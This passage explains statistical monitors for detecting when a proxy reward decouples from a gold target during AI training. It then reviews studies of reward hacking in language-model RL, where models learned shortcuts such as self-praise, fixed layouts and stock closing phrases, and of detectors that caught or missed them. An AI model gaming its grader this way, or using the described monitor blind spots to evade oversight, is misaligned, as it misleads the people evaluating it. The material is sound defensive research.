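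Breaks near the end of a log are easy to miss. With 60 rows, the usual search excludes splits after row 51, which is where a team that stopped a run because it looked wrong would expect the break. Typically, the last few rows have a cluster of large residuals, all positive or all negative, but the sup-F is still unremarkable. Hansen describes another test, by Andrews, for breaks this late. It computes a statistic from the last m rows and compares it with the same statistic for every earlier block of m consecutive rows. If fewer than 5% of the earlier blocks are as extreme, the ending is unusual. The analyst should choose m before looking at the residuals.

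Gradual change can produce a convincing but meaningless break date. In one of Zivot's simulations, the slope changed slightly at every step, and sup-F reached 113 with an estimated break at observation 77, although nothing special had happened there. A broad peak in F or a wide interval for the date is a warning sign of gradual change. Hansen's 1992 test detects both gradual drift and sudden breaks, with a separate statistic for each coefficient. In Zivot's example, the slope's statistic was 4.08, against a 5% threshold of 0.47. The analyst can then plot the slope over a moving window and report the period in which it fell.

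In a large log, even a trivial change is statistically significant. If the correlation is 0.80 in 100,000 rows and 0.79 in the next 100,000, the difference is about six standard errors, so the p-value is tiny even though the correlation has barely changed. Dette and colleagues also develop a test of whether a change exceeds a size fixed in advance. A team that would act only on a fall of at least 0.05 should test for a fall of that size.

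Testing many pairs of metrics also creates false breaks. Twenty proxies and five gold measures make 100 pairs, so about five would show a break at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. False breaks tend to fall at unrelated dates, while a real one often affects several pairs at about the same time. Dividing the significance level by 100 keeps the chance of any false break below 5%, but it makes real breaks harder to detect. For a known date and 60 rows, it raises the threshold for F from 3.2 to 8.7. Naming one main pair in advance avoids most of this problem, and breaks found in the other pairs can be checked on a second training run.

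### An illustration: one simulated training log

This log is simulated. In each of 24 intervals between checkpoints, the proxy rises by 1, 2 or 3 points. The gold score rises by 0.8 times as much up to interval 14 and 0.2 times as much afterwards, plus noise of up to 0.7 points either way. The analyst sees only the scores.

| Intervals | Proxy gains | Gold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 1.9, 1.8, 0.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.2, 1.5, 2.4 |
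| 9–16 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.1, 1.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0.7, 2.0, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 17–24 | 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 1.0, −0.3, 0.7, 0.0, 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 |

The analyst starts with the two scores, which both rise and have a correlation of 0.97 over the whole run. But the residuals from a line fitted to the scores rise from −2.9 to +3.8 at checkpoint 14, then fall to −4.0. Either the long-run relationship has broken or there never was one, so the analyst turns to the gains, which have no trend.

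Fitting one line to all 24 gains leaves a squared error of 13.02. The analyst doesn't know in advance when the break occurred, if there was one, so they try every split from interval 4 to interval 20.

| Split after interval | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.3 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 27.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2.1 |

At interval 14, the separate lines leave errors of 1.78 and 1.67, which gives F = 27.7, well above the threshold of 5.86. That threshold is for large samples, so the analyst also calculates the chance of getting an F this large at a single date if there were no break, which is about 0.0000017. Multiplying by the 17 dates gives 0.00003. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, but it is still low enough to leave little doubt that there is a break.

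Neighbouring residuals from the separate lines have a correlation of −0.32, within the ±0.41 expected by chance for 24 rows. Searching each part for another break, with at least four intervals on each side of the split, gives no F above 1.2. The sharp peak at interval 14 suggests a sudden change, and its date is uncertain by only about 1.2 intervals either way.

For a typical proxy gain of 2 points, the average gold gain fell from 1.65 to 0.39, a drop of 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.62). If the team had decided beforehand that a drop of 0.5 would matter, this drop is clearly large enough. The estimated slope fell from 0.55 to 0.25, but the standard error of that difference is 0.22, so the data are not enough to show that the slope changed. In fact, the slope is the only thing that changed in the rule that generated the data, but the proxy gains range only from 1 to 3 points,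 which is too narrow to distinguish a flatter line from a lower one.

The other tests do worse on the same log. The CUSUM crosses its boundary only at interval 23 with the noise estimate that Zeileis and colleagues use, and never with Estima's. The correlation between gains is 0.76 before the break, 0.43 after it and 0.40 overall. The overall figure is lower than both because the average gold gain fell, which violates the correlation test's assumption.

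An analyst can run the same steps on a real log with the R package strucchange. Its description, *Testing, Monitoring, and Dating Structural Changes* (2026), lists the F and CUSUM tests and estimates of break dates with confidence intervals.

In the simulated log, every proxy score after checkpoint 14 is higher than every score before it. The data could therefore also fit a single fixed curve relating gold scores to proxy scores that flattens as proxy scores rise. Ruling this out would require gold measurements of outputs from after checkpoint 14 whose proxy scores fall within the earlier range.

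## Raising an alarm while the system runs

While a system is running, a team has to decide after each new gold measurement whether to intervene. A test designed to be run once on a finished log raises too many false alarms if the team repeats it after each measurement.

Suppose nothing has changed and a team runs a test at the 5% level every week. If each test uses only that week's labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in k weeks is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. If each test uses all the labels so far, the tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. The last column assumes normally distributed data in equal weekly batches.

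| Weekly looks | Chance of a false alarm, new labels only | Chance of a false alarm, all labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

The last column also reaches 100% eventually. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that if a one-shot test is repeated with every new observation, it will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because the average of a growing sample, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually passes any fixed limit. Rolling z-tests on a judge model's scores also accumulate false alarms. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this problem back to the 1940s, and cites a survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted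 checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

A team can make repeated tests valid by dividing one error budget among them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, with a budget of 10%. Halving the allowance each time gives 5% to the first test and about 0.01% to the tenth. The margin of error then stops shrinking, because the stricter allowances cancel the benefit of the extra data. Reducing the allowance more slowly worked better, but the bounds were still looser at every sample size than a bound designed for continuous monitoring.

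### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a monitor for continuous use, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It is a running total that never goes below zero, so a long period of good early readings does not offset bad later ones, as it can in the CUSUM of recursive residuals.

To detect decoupling, a team applies it to the residuals of the target on the proxy. The team fits a line to baseline data and keeps that line fixed. It divides each new residual by the standard deviation of the baseline residuals to get z, and chooses d, the size of fall it wants to detect, in the same units. It then updates the total after each reading:

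new total = max(0, old total − d z − d²/2)

The team adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the old total. This ratio compares how probable the reading is after a fall of size d with how probable it is if nothing has changed. For d = 1, the team subtracts z and 0.5 from the old total and replaces any negative result with zero.

In this invented example, the baseline predicts a target of 0.8 times the proxy, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the alarm threshold is 4. The relationship between proxy and target changes after the fourth reading.

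| Reading | Proxy | Target | Line predicts | Residual | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.40 | +0.18 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.04 | 0.80 | −0.84 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1.20 | −0.36 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.20 | −1.02 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
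| 8 | 2.0 | 1.06 | 1.60 | −0.54 | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | −0.90 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.78 | −1.3 | 4.4 |

The alarm came at the tenth reading, although every residual was less than two standard deviations from the line. The total was last at zero after reading 4, which gives an estimate of when the change happened. The average target was 0.37 before the change and 0.59 after it, so a chart of gold scores alone would have looked like progress.

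### Run length and delay

The threshold determines both the average run length and the detection delay. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the link by treating each climb from zero as an attempt to reach the threshold, b. If nothing has changed, an attempt succeeds with probability at most e⁻ᵇ. Each attempt takes at least one reading, so the average run length is at least eᵇ. After the change, the total rises on average by the KL divergence, D, at each reading, so it takes about b/D readings to reach the threshold. Setting b to the logarithm of the run length gives roughly the theoretical minimum delay:

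delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

The logarithm of a run length of 10,000 is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation has D = 0.5, so the delay is about 18 observations. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation has D = 0.03125, so the delay is about 295 observations.

The formula is accurate only for extremely long run lengths. At 10,000 it overstates the delay, because attempts take more than one reading on average, especially when the shift is small. A lower threshold therefore achieves the same run length. David Siegmund's approximation for normal readings takes this into account:

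average run length ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / D

delay ≈ (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ) / D

Here x is the threshold plus 1.17d.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the simple formula | Delay by the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 295 | 153 |

The threshold of 4 in the worked example gives a run length of about 340 and an average delay of about 8 readings. A rule based only on the latest residual, with the same run length, would take about 25 readings to detect the same shift.

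These figures assume that the team knows the distribution of the residuals and the size of the shift. If the real fall is smaller than d/2, the total doesn't tend to climb. Wang and Xie describe monitors that search over many possible shift sizes and starting dates. Searching only recent readings saves computation, but the window must contain at least log(run length)/D readings for the smallest shift of interest, which is 295 in the last row. If the baseline average residual is estimated from 50 readings, its standard error is 0.14 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the run length from 340 to about 140.

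A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 readings can still raise a false alarm much sooner. A CUSUM raises false alarms at a roughly constant rate, so the chance of one in the first 1,000 readings is about 10%. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, warns that a long average run length can hide a high risk of early false alarms. For example, a useless monitor could raise the alarm immediately if a coin lands heads and after 20,000 readings if it lands tails. Its average run length would also be about 10,000.

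### E-processes as betting accounts

An e-process is a measure of evidence that a team can check at any time, and it does not require normally distributed data. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a game in which a sceptic starts with $1 and bets the whole balance on each reading, against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets can never take the balance below zero, and if the claim is true, they must be fair or unfavourable to the sceptic. A large balance is therefore evidence against the claim.

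Suppose experts check a random sample of the answers that a proxy accepted, and at most 10% were bad in the baseline period. One possible bet multiplies the account by 2.8 when an answer is bad and by 0.8 when it is good. At a 10% rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. An account that starts at $1 falls to $0.14 if 2 of the next 20 answers checked are bad, and grows to $21 if 6 are.

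Because the factors multiply, we measure the account's growth by the logarithm of its balance. If 30% of answers are now bad, the log balance rises by an average of 0.3 log 2.8 + 0.7 log 0.8 = 0.153 per label, so the balance typically reaches $20 after about 20 labels. At the old rate of 10%, the log balance falls by an average of 0.098 per label.

By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the account ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops on reaching $20. Fair bets can't raise the average final balance above the starting $1, so at most one account in 20 can end with $20. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often the team checks.

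The same bet works for any badness score between 0 and 1 whose baseline average is at most m. The factor is 1 + λ(score − m), and the example uses λ = 2 and m = 0.1. The sceptic can choose λ using past readings but not the one about to arrive. Each bet must also be fair given everything that came before. If residuals at neighbouring checkpoints tend to have the same sign, this condition can fail and cause false alarms.

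### From e-processes to e-detectors

A single account is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 200 labels at the old rate, a typical account contains about three billionths of a dollar. It would then need about 150 labels at the new rate to reach $20, compared with 20 for a new account.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by opening another $1 account at every reading. If all the accounts make the same bets, their combined balance is easy to update:

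new total = factor × (old total + 1)

The team raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as $10,000. If nothing has changed, each account has an average balance of at most $1, so the average total at the alarm can't exceed the average number of accounts opened by then, which is the average run length. Since the total at the alarm is at least $10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 readings. Ramdas proved that the chance of a false alarm in the first t readings is at most t divided by the threshold, which is 1% for the first 100 readings here. This bound rules out monitors like the coin toss.

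Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' margins of victory and defeat over eight basketball seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin was at most −1 before the change. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons, the detector found an improvement in early 2015, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

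The delay depends on how well the bets suit the change. In the example with 30% bad answers, reaching a threshold of $10,000 takes roughly 9.21/0.153 = 60 labels. A team that doesn't know how large the change will be can split each dollar equally among five bet sizes. If one of the five is the size used in the example, splitting adds at most log(5)/0.153, or about 11 labels.

For normally distributed readings and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the combined accounts take about 170 readings to reach $10,000. An exactly calibrated CUSUM takes about 150 to raise the alarm. Using the largest account instead of the total gives a betting version of the CUSUM, which takes about 270 at the same $10,000 threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend the total, which always raises the alarm at least as early.

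*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the theoretical minimum delay to cases where many distributions count as unchanged. D is then the divergence from the closest of them. The paper also builds a detector for bounded scores that approaches this minimum as the required run length grows, so betting is not inherently slow. But allowing more distributions to count as unchanged makes D smaller, which increases the delay for every monitor.

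A stricter guarantee slows detection. If the initial balances of all the accounts add up to only $1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Under a schedule of decreasing deposits, the account opened at reading 10,000 starts with at most $0.0001. It must therefore grow at least 10,000 times more than an account that starts with $1, which takes at least 18 extra readings for a shift of one standard deviation. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

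### Monitoring two metrics that drift together

When both metrics climb during training, residuals from a line fitted to them are useful for monitoring only if the metrics are cointegrated. *Sequential monitoring for cointegrating regressions* (Trapani and Whitehouse, 2020) develops a monitor for this relationship.

The monitor begins with a calibration period of m readings, during which the relationship between the metrics must be stable. The analyst fits a line to these readings, keeps it fixed, and adds up the squared residuals of later readings. This sum grows at a steady rate while the relationship holds, and faster if the slope changes or the relationship disappears. After a change in slope, every residual includes that change multiplied by the proxy, which keeps drifting further from where it started. If the relationship disappears, the gap between the metrics drifts and no longer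 tends to return to its usual level.

Trapani and Whitehouse compare the sum with a reference curve at each step. They use random numbers to turn the comparison into a score whose distribution they know if nothing has changed, then keep a running total of these scores. The alarm goes off when the size of this total crosses the boundary

c × √m × (1 + k/m) × (k/(m + k))^η

where k is the number of readings since calibration. The constant c keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at about 5% or less. The boundary rises because a longer total wanders further by chance. With η = 0 it starts high, so early breaks take longer to detect. A value of 0.45 starts the boundary near zero but requires a larger c. In simulations, this setting detected breaks sooner and still kept false alarms below 5% in most cases.

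When 200 of 400 readings were used for calibration, the monitor detected a doubling of the slope after an average of 2.7 readings, one of the best results. It generally took longer to detect the loss of a relationship. With only 25 calibration readings, the false-alarm rate was above 5%, which is a serious limitation for training runs with few checkpoints.

Trapani and Whitehouse also applied the monitor to American house prices, using the 80 quarters from 1976 to 1995 for calibration. It raised an alarm in the third quarter of 2005 for the relationship between prices and rents, and in the first quarter of 2004 for a second model, which related prices to income and the housing stock. An earlier analysis had dated the breakdowns 11 and 9 quarters sooner, respectively, but it repeated ordinary tests on a growing sample without correcting for the number of tests. An alarm doesn't show which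 of the two changes happened, so the analyst needs further tests.

### Many cheap scores and a few gold labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that reacts only to changes that do harm. It tracks risk, the average of a bounded loss such as the share of wrong answers. The team first labels a baseline sample and computes an upper confidence bound on its risk. As labels arrive after deployment, the team updates a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. This lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

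lower bound on current risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

If average risk never exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. This holds however the data drift, provided the readings are independent. In one simulation with 1,000 baseline labels, the upper bound on baseline risk was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. The tolerance was 5 points, so an alarm required the lower bound on current risk to exceed the baseline estimate by about 7.5 points.

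Podkopaev and Ramdas use only labelled readings. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps their alarm rule and guarantee but adds cheap labels from another model. Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 1,500 answers wrong. On a separate random sample of 100, the judge marks 10% wrong and experts mark 16% wrong. The judge therefore underestimates the error rate by 6 points on the sample, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 6 = 18%.

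The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however poor the judge is, but a good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the experts disagree on 8 of the 100 answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the expert labels alone. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 160 of them. With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both judge averages by a weight, set from past data according to how well the judge's losses track the true ones.

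Their experiments used 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled items at each step, and δ was 0.25, a high allowance for false alarms. The first task was image classification with gradually increasing noise. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200.

| Task | True average risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with labels and cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
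| Images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

A third monitor, which used no true labels, did not raise an alarm in the image experiment. On the question task, the method saved about 30 gold labels by using 7,500 cheap model-generated labels, a modest gain. Better labelling models helped more. With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the average alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay after the limit by about a third. With the weakest model and a fixed weight, it came at step 528, almost no better than using gold labels alone.

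Averaging risk since monitoring began makes late changes slow to detect. On the question task, the average took 80 steps to pass the limit after the questions became harder. If risk jumps by a constant amount, the same change at step 2,000 would take 800 steps to detect. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting another test at every step, similar to opening new betting accounts, and raising an alarm when any test does. This guarantees an average run length (the mean number of steps before a false alarm) of at least 1/δ, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

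If the judge is also the proxy, decoupling slows the monitor just as the proxy fails. As the optimiser finds answers that the judge overrates, the judge's labels track the experts' less closely and save fewer gold labels, although the correction still works. A judge that makes different errors from the proxy is therefore a better source of cheap labels. Li combines a similar correction with an e-process to monitor products that a judge model scores.

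### Choosing a monitor

The best choice depends on the data, the supply of gold labels and what the team does after an alarm.

| Monitor | Data | Gold labels | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of residuals | Independent, roughly normal residuals and a known size of shift | Regular labels and a long baseline | Low, such as an extra audit |
| E-detector | Yes-or-no labels or bounded scores with an unknown distribution | Regular labels | Moderate, such as a day's pause in training |
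| E-process accounts that share $1 | The same as for an e-detector | More labels, especially if the change comes late | High, such as withdrawing a model |
| Cointegration monitor | Two metrics that drift together | One at every checkpoint, with at least 50 for calibration | Moderate or high, over a run of fixed length |
| Labelled risk monitor | Bounded losses that may drift harmlessly | One for every reading | High |
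| Prediction-powered monitor | Bounded losses and many outputs that a good judge can score | A small random sample at every step | High |

A CUSUM is a good start for a team that audits a few answers a day and can investigate an alarm with little effort. If the residuals are clearly not normal, or nobody can say how large a fall to expect, an e-detector is safer and often not much slower.

### When the baseline is already contaminated

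The main weakness of these monitors is that they miss any decoupling between proxy and target that is already present when the team collects its baseline, because they treat the damaged relationship as normal.

Suppose the target fell by one standard deviation halfway through the baseline period. The fitted line would then be half a standard deviation too low, and mixing old and new readings would make the residuals look more variable. Later residuals would average only 0.45 standard deviations below the line, and the CUSUM from the worked example would take about 40 readings to raise an alarm instead of 8. If the target fell before the baseline period began, the residuals would average zero and any alarm would be due to chance.

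*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents more flexible detectors, which do not require anyone to specify what the data looked like before the change. They raise an alarm when no single distribution in a broad class explains all the readings well. But they still need some readings from before the change, because a change present from the first reading looks the same as no change.

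A rolling baseline continuously absorbs the drift it is used to detect. If the target falls behind the proxy by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, a baseline made of the last 50 readings is always only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the newest one, even after the total fall has reached several standard deviations.

The baseline should therefore come from the base policy, before optimisation on the proxy began, and stay fixed. If the team kept outputs from that period, experts can label them later. The team should also test the baseline for a break before relying on it, although this test can't detect a fall that happened before the first baseline reading.

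## Detecting divergence in training when the target is not measured

Many training runs lack the gold measurements that these monitors need. Their logs often contain only prompts, the model's answers and proxy scores. Decoupling cannot be detected from the scores alone, because they rise in the same way whether the answers are improving or the grader is overrating them. The evidence has to come from the answers, from how the grader's scores change when the answers are altered, or from earlier runs that were checked for cheating.

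To test a detector for such logs, researchers need runs where they already know what went wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made some by giving a grader a bias on purpose. Their environment, CHERRL, trains a language model on

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge model gives the clean score by grading the answer against written criteria. Another judge sets the bonus to 1 if it detects a single feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The clean score stands in for the target, so the researchers know exactly how much of the proxy reward comes from the bias.

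Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of health questions. The four biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed three-part layout. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were warm tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those features on those tasks, so training might have had to run much longer before the bonus had an effect.

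Training with the self-praise bias harmed the model, but the harm was easy to miss. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. A team relying on Arena-Hard would therefore have preferred the model that praised itself.

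### Deciding when divergence has begun

CHERRL defines the onset of decoupling as the first training step at which two signals, each smoothed over five steps, have both reached their thresholds. The first signal is the reward gap, which is the average proxy reward minus the average clean score at a given step. The second is the shortcut share, which is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which a pattern-matching program finds the favoured feature.

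They repeat this with gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and share thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They use the most common of the twelve resulting dates as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the range.

| Tasks and bias | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
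| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Since the bonus adds either 0.5 or nothing, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of all answers earned it. Both conditions therefore measure how common the shortcut is. Neither requires the clean score to fall, so the rule is suitable for early warning, but an onset detected this way does not prove harm.

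Other definitions of onset would give different dates. Laidlaw and colleagues' standard is that the policy does worse than the base policy. The HealthBench runs with the word and tone biases might never meet it, since they ended with benchmark scores of 44.4 and 43.2, both above the original 42.8. A team could also use the peak of the gold reward, but could identify that peak only after the reward had declined. Even within one definition, the date can depend heavily on the threshold, as in the layout run, where the twelve dates span 142 steps.

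### Why some shortcuts appear early

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the shortcut tended to accompany successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no association. If 20 of 200 successful answers and 34 of 200 failed ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 20/180 = 0.11 among successes and 34/166 = 0.20 among failures, so the odds ratio is 0.54.

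Within each set of tasks, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut often appears in successful answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers succeed. A shortcut that mostly appears in failures gets little of this reinforcement and takes longer to spread. The pattern held in the runs they repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

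The evidence is still thin. The rank correlation across the six runs is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 6% of the time if the two measures were unrelated. The two lowest odds ratios and the two latest onsets also all come from self-praise runs, so something else about self-praise could explain the pattern. The odds ratio is also hard to use as an early warning without gold measurements, because calculating it requires knowing which answers succeeded. Even with the 400 labels in the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.98.

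How fast a shortcut spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. When asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, the tone and the self-praise at least 95% of the time each, but the layout only 66% of the time. In the layout run, the shortcut share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other shortcuts spread much faster.

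### Finding the onset from answers and proxy scores

Wang and colleagues then tested detectors that had no access to the clean score or the bonus. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for opening checkpoints, counting patterns, running Python code and recording hypotheses. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that could explain the difference, measures how often the shortcut appears at several checkpoints, and searches more closely where its frequency rises.

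They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same files, and with monitors that judged one step at a time and also received the model's reasoning. The distances below are in training steps, summed over all runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Runs detected | Distance from onset | Distance outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
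| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |
| Step-by-step monitor with proxy scores | 3 of 6 | 300 | 255 |

The first two rows use the same underlying model, so the difference between them comes from the tools and the search procedure. The totals also don't show large single errors. Most of the Opus total comes from the layout run, which Opus dated to step 121 instead of 301.

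Both step-by-step monitors missed the shortcuts in all three HealthBench runs. One shortcut was to end answers with a phrase such as "feel free to ask", which is unremarkable in any single answer about health. The evidence of the shortcut is that the phrase goes from rare to routine during training. The monitors checked three answers at each of 16 steps, too few to measure that rise. If 20% of answers contain a shortcut, a sample of three has none about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Giving the monitors the proxy scores did not help.

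Contrasting checkpoints works only if the search includes the middle of the run. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the VerInstruct word bias to step 631, the final one, instead of step 116. If a person auditing a log by hand finds a phrase in 2% of high-scoring answers at step 100 and 70% at step 600, they can avoid this mistake by counting it at several steps in between and sampling more densely where the count rises.

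These tests dated the hacking from the complete log, so they do not measure how soon a detector would flag it during training. All six runs tested contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The two runs without hacking would have been a natural control. Even for biases of this kind, six detections out of six are weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that finds only 61% of cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all six.

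### Changing the answers to test the grader

A team that can still run the grader can also alter the answers and score them again. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses this method to separate a score's sensitivity to exploitable features, such as formatting, from its sensitivity to content. One set of alterations changes the format but preserves the meaning, which should barely move the score if it depends on quality. Another set damages the content but preserves the format, which should make such a score drop clearly.

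These invented scores come from one unchanged grader at two checkpoints.

| Answers scored | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote them | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Same content in plain format | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Same format with key facts made wrong | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The proxy score rose by 0.20 during training, but in plain format it fell by 0.01, so the whole gain depends on formatting. Wrong facts lowered the score by 0.25 points at the early checkpoint and by only 0.08 at the late one. The grader is the same at both checkpoints, but the policy has moved to answers whose scores depend less on factual accuracy.

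The test needs no gold scores, but someone has to decide what counts as format. Some formatting helps readers, and a rewrite that removes a numbered list may also make the steps harder to follow. People therefore have to check that a sample of the rewritten answers keeps its original meaning. Shortcuts in the content are harder to detect. If a grader rewards confident invented details, deleting them looks like damage to the content, so the fall in score would seem justified.

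The first version of the same paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), used a different design that requires measuring the target. It combined six detectors for agents in games and simulated control tasks. One computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over a window of 50 time steps and raised an alarm if the correlation fell more than 0.5 below the value learned early in training. Another compared the ratio of the two rewards with its usual value. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the combined system's alarms were correct, and it detected 81.7% of the hacked episodes.

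Those percentages do not cover the stress tests. They are also weak evidence of how the system would perform on logs with proxy scores alone, because removing either of the two detectors that use the true reward harmed the system more than removing any of the other four. The threshold of 0.5 can also miss large falls in correlation. A fall from a normal level of 0.8 to 0.35 would not trigger it, because the change is only 0.45.

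### Indirect signs of trouble

Other signals come from the models involved in training. They indicate that something has changed or that the proxy is scoring unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that answers have become worse.

A team can train several reward models and look for answers on which they disagree. But the models can agree and all be wrong, for example if they all score confident answers too highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that training against an ensemble reduced reward hacking, but some hacks survived because all the reward models made similar errors. Disagreement can also rise on answers that are good but unusual.

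Over-optimisation can also show up in the reward model's internal representation of answers. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before reducing it to a score, and similar answers usually have similar numbers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys work by Miao and colleagues, who found that answers from over-optimised policies fall outside the compact region that ordinary answers occupy. The index developed by Miao and colleagues flags extreme outliers as an early sign of hacking, even when the scores look normal.

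This method requires access to the reward model's internals, and it misses shortcuts that the model represents as ordinary good answers. For example, friendly closing phrases are common in normal text, so an answer that ends with one may not be an outlier. The method can also raise false alarms, because a policy that discovers a better kind of answer may also produce outliers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also report that, during hacking, the overall size of the activations in the policy's final layer dropped sharply compared with the model before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the policy is ignoring the user's input and falling back on a template. Monitoring activation size takes little compute, but a policy could exploit the grader while still using every detail of the question, and there would then be no clear reason to expect a drop.

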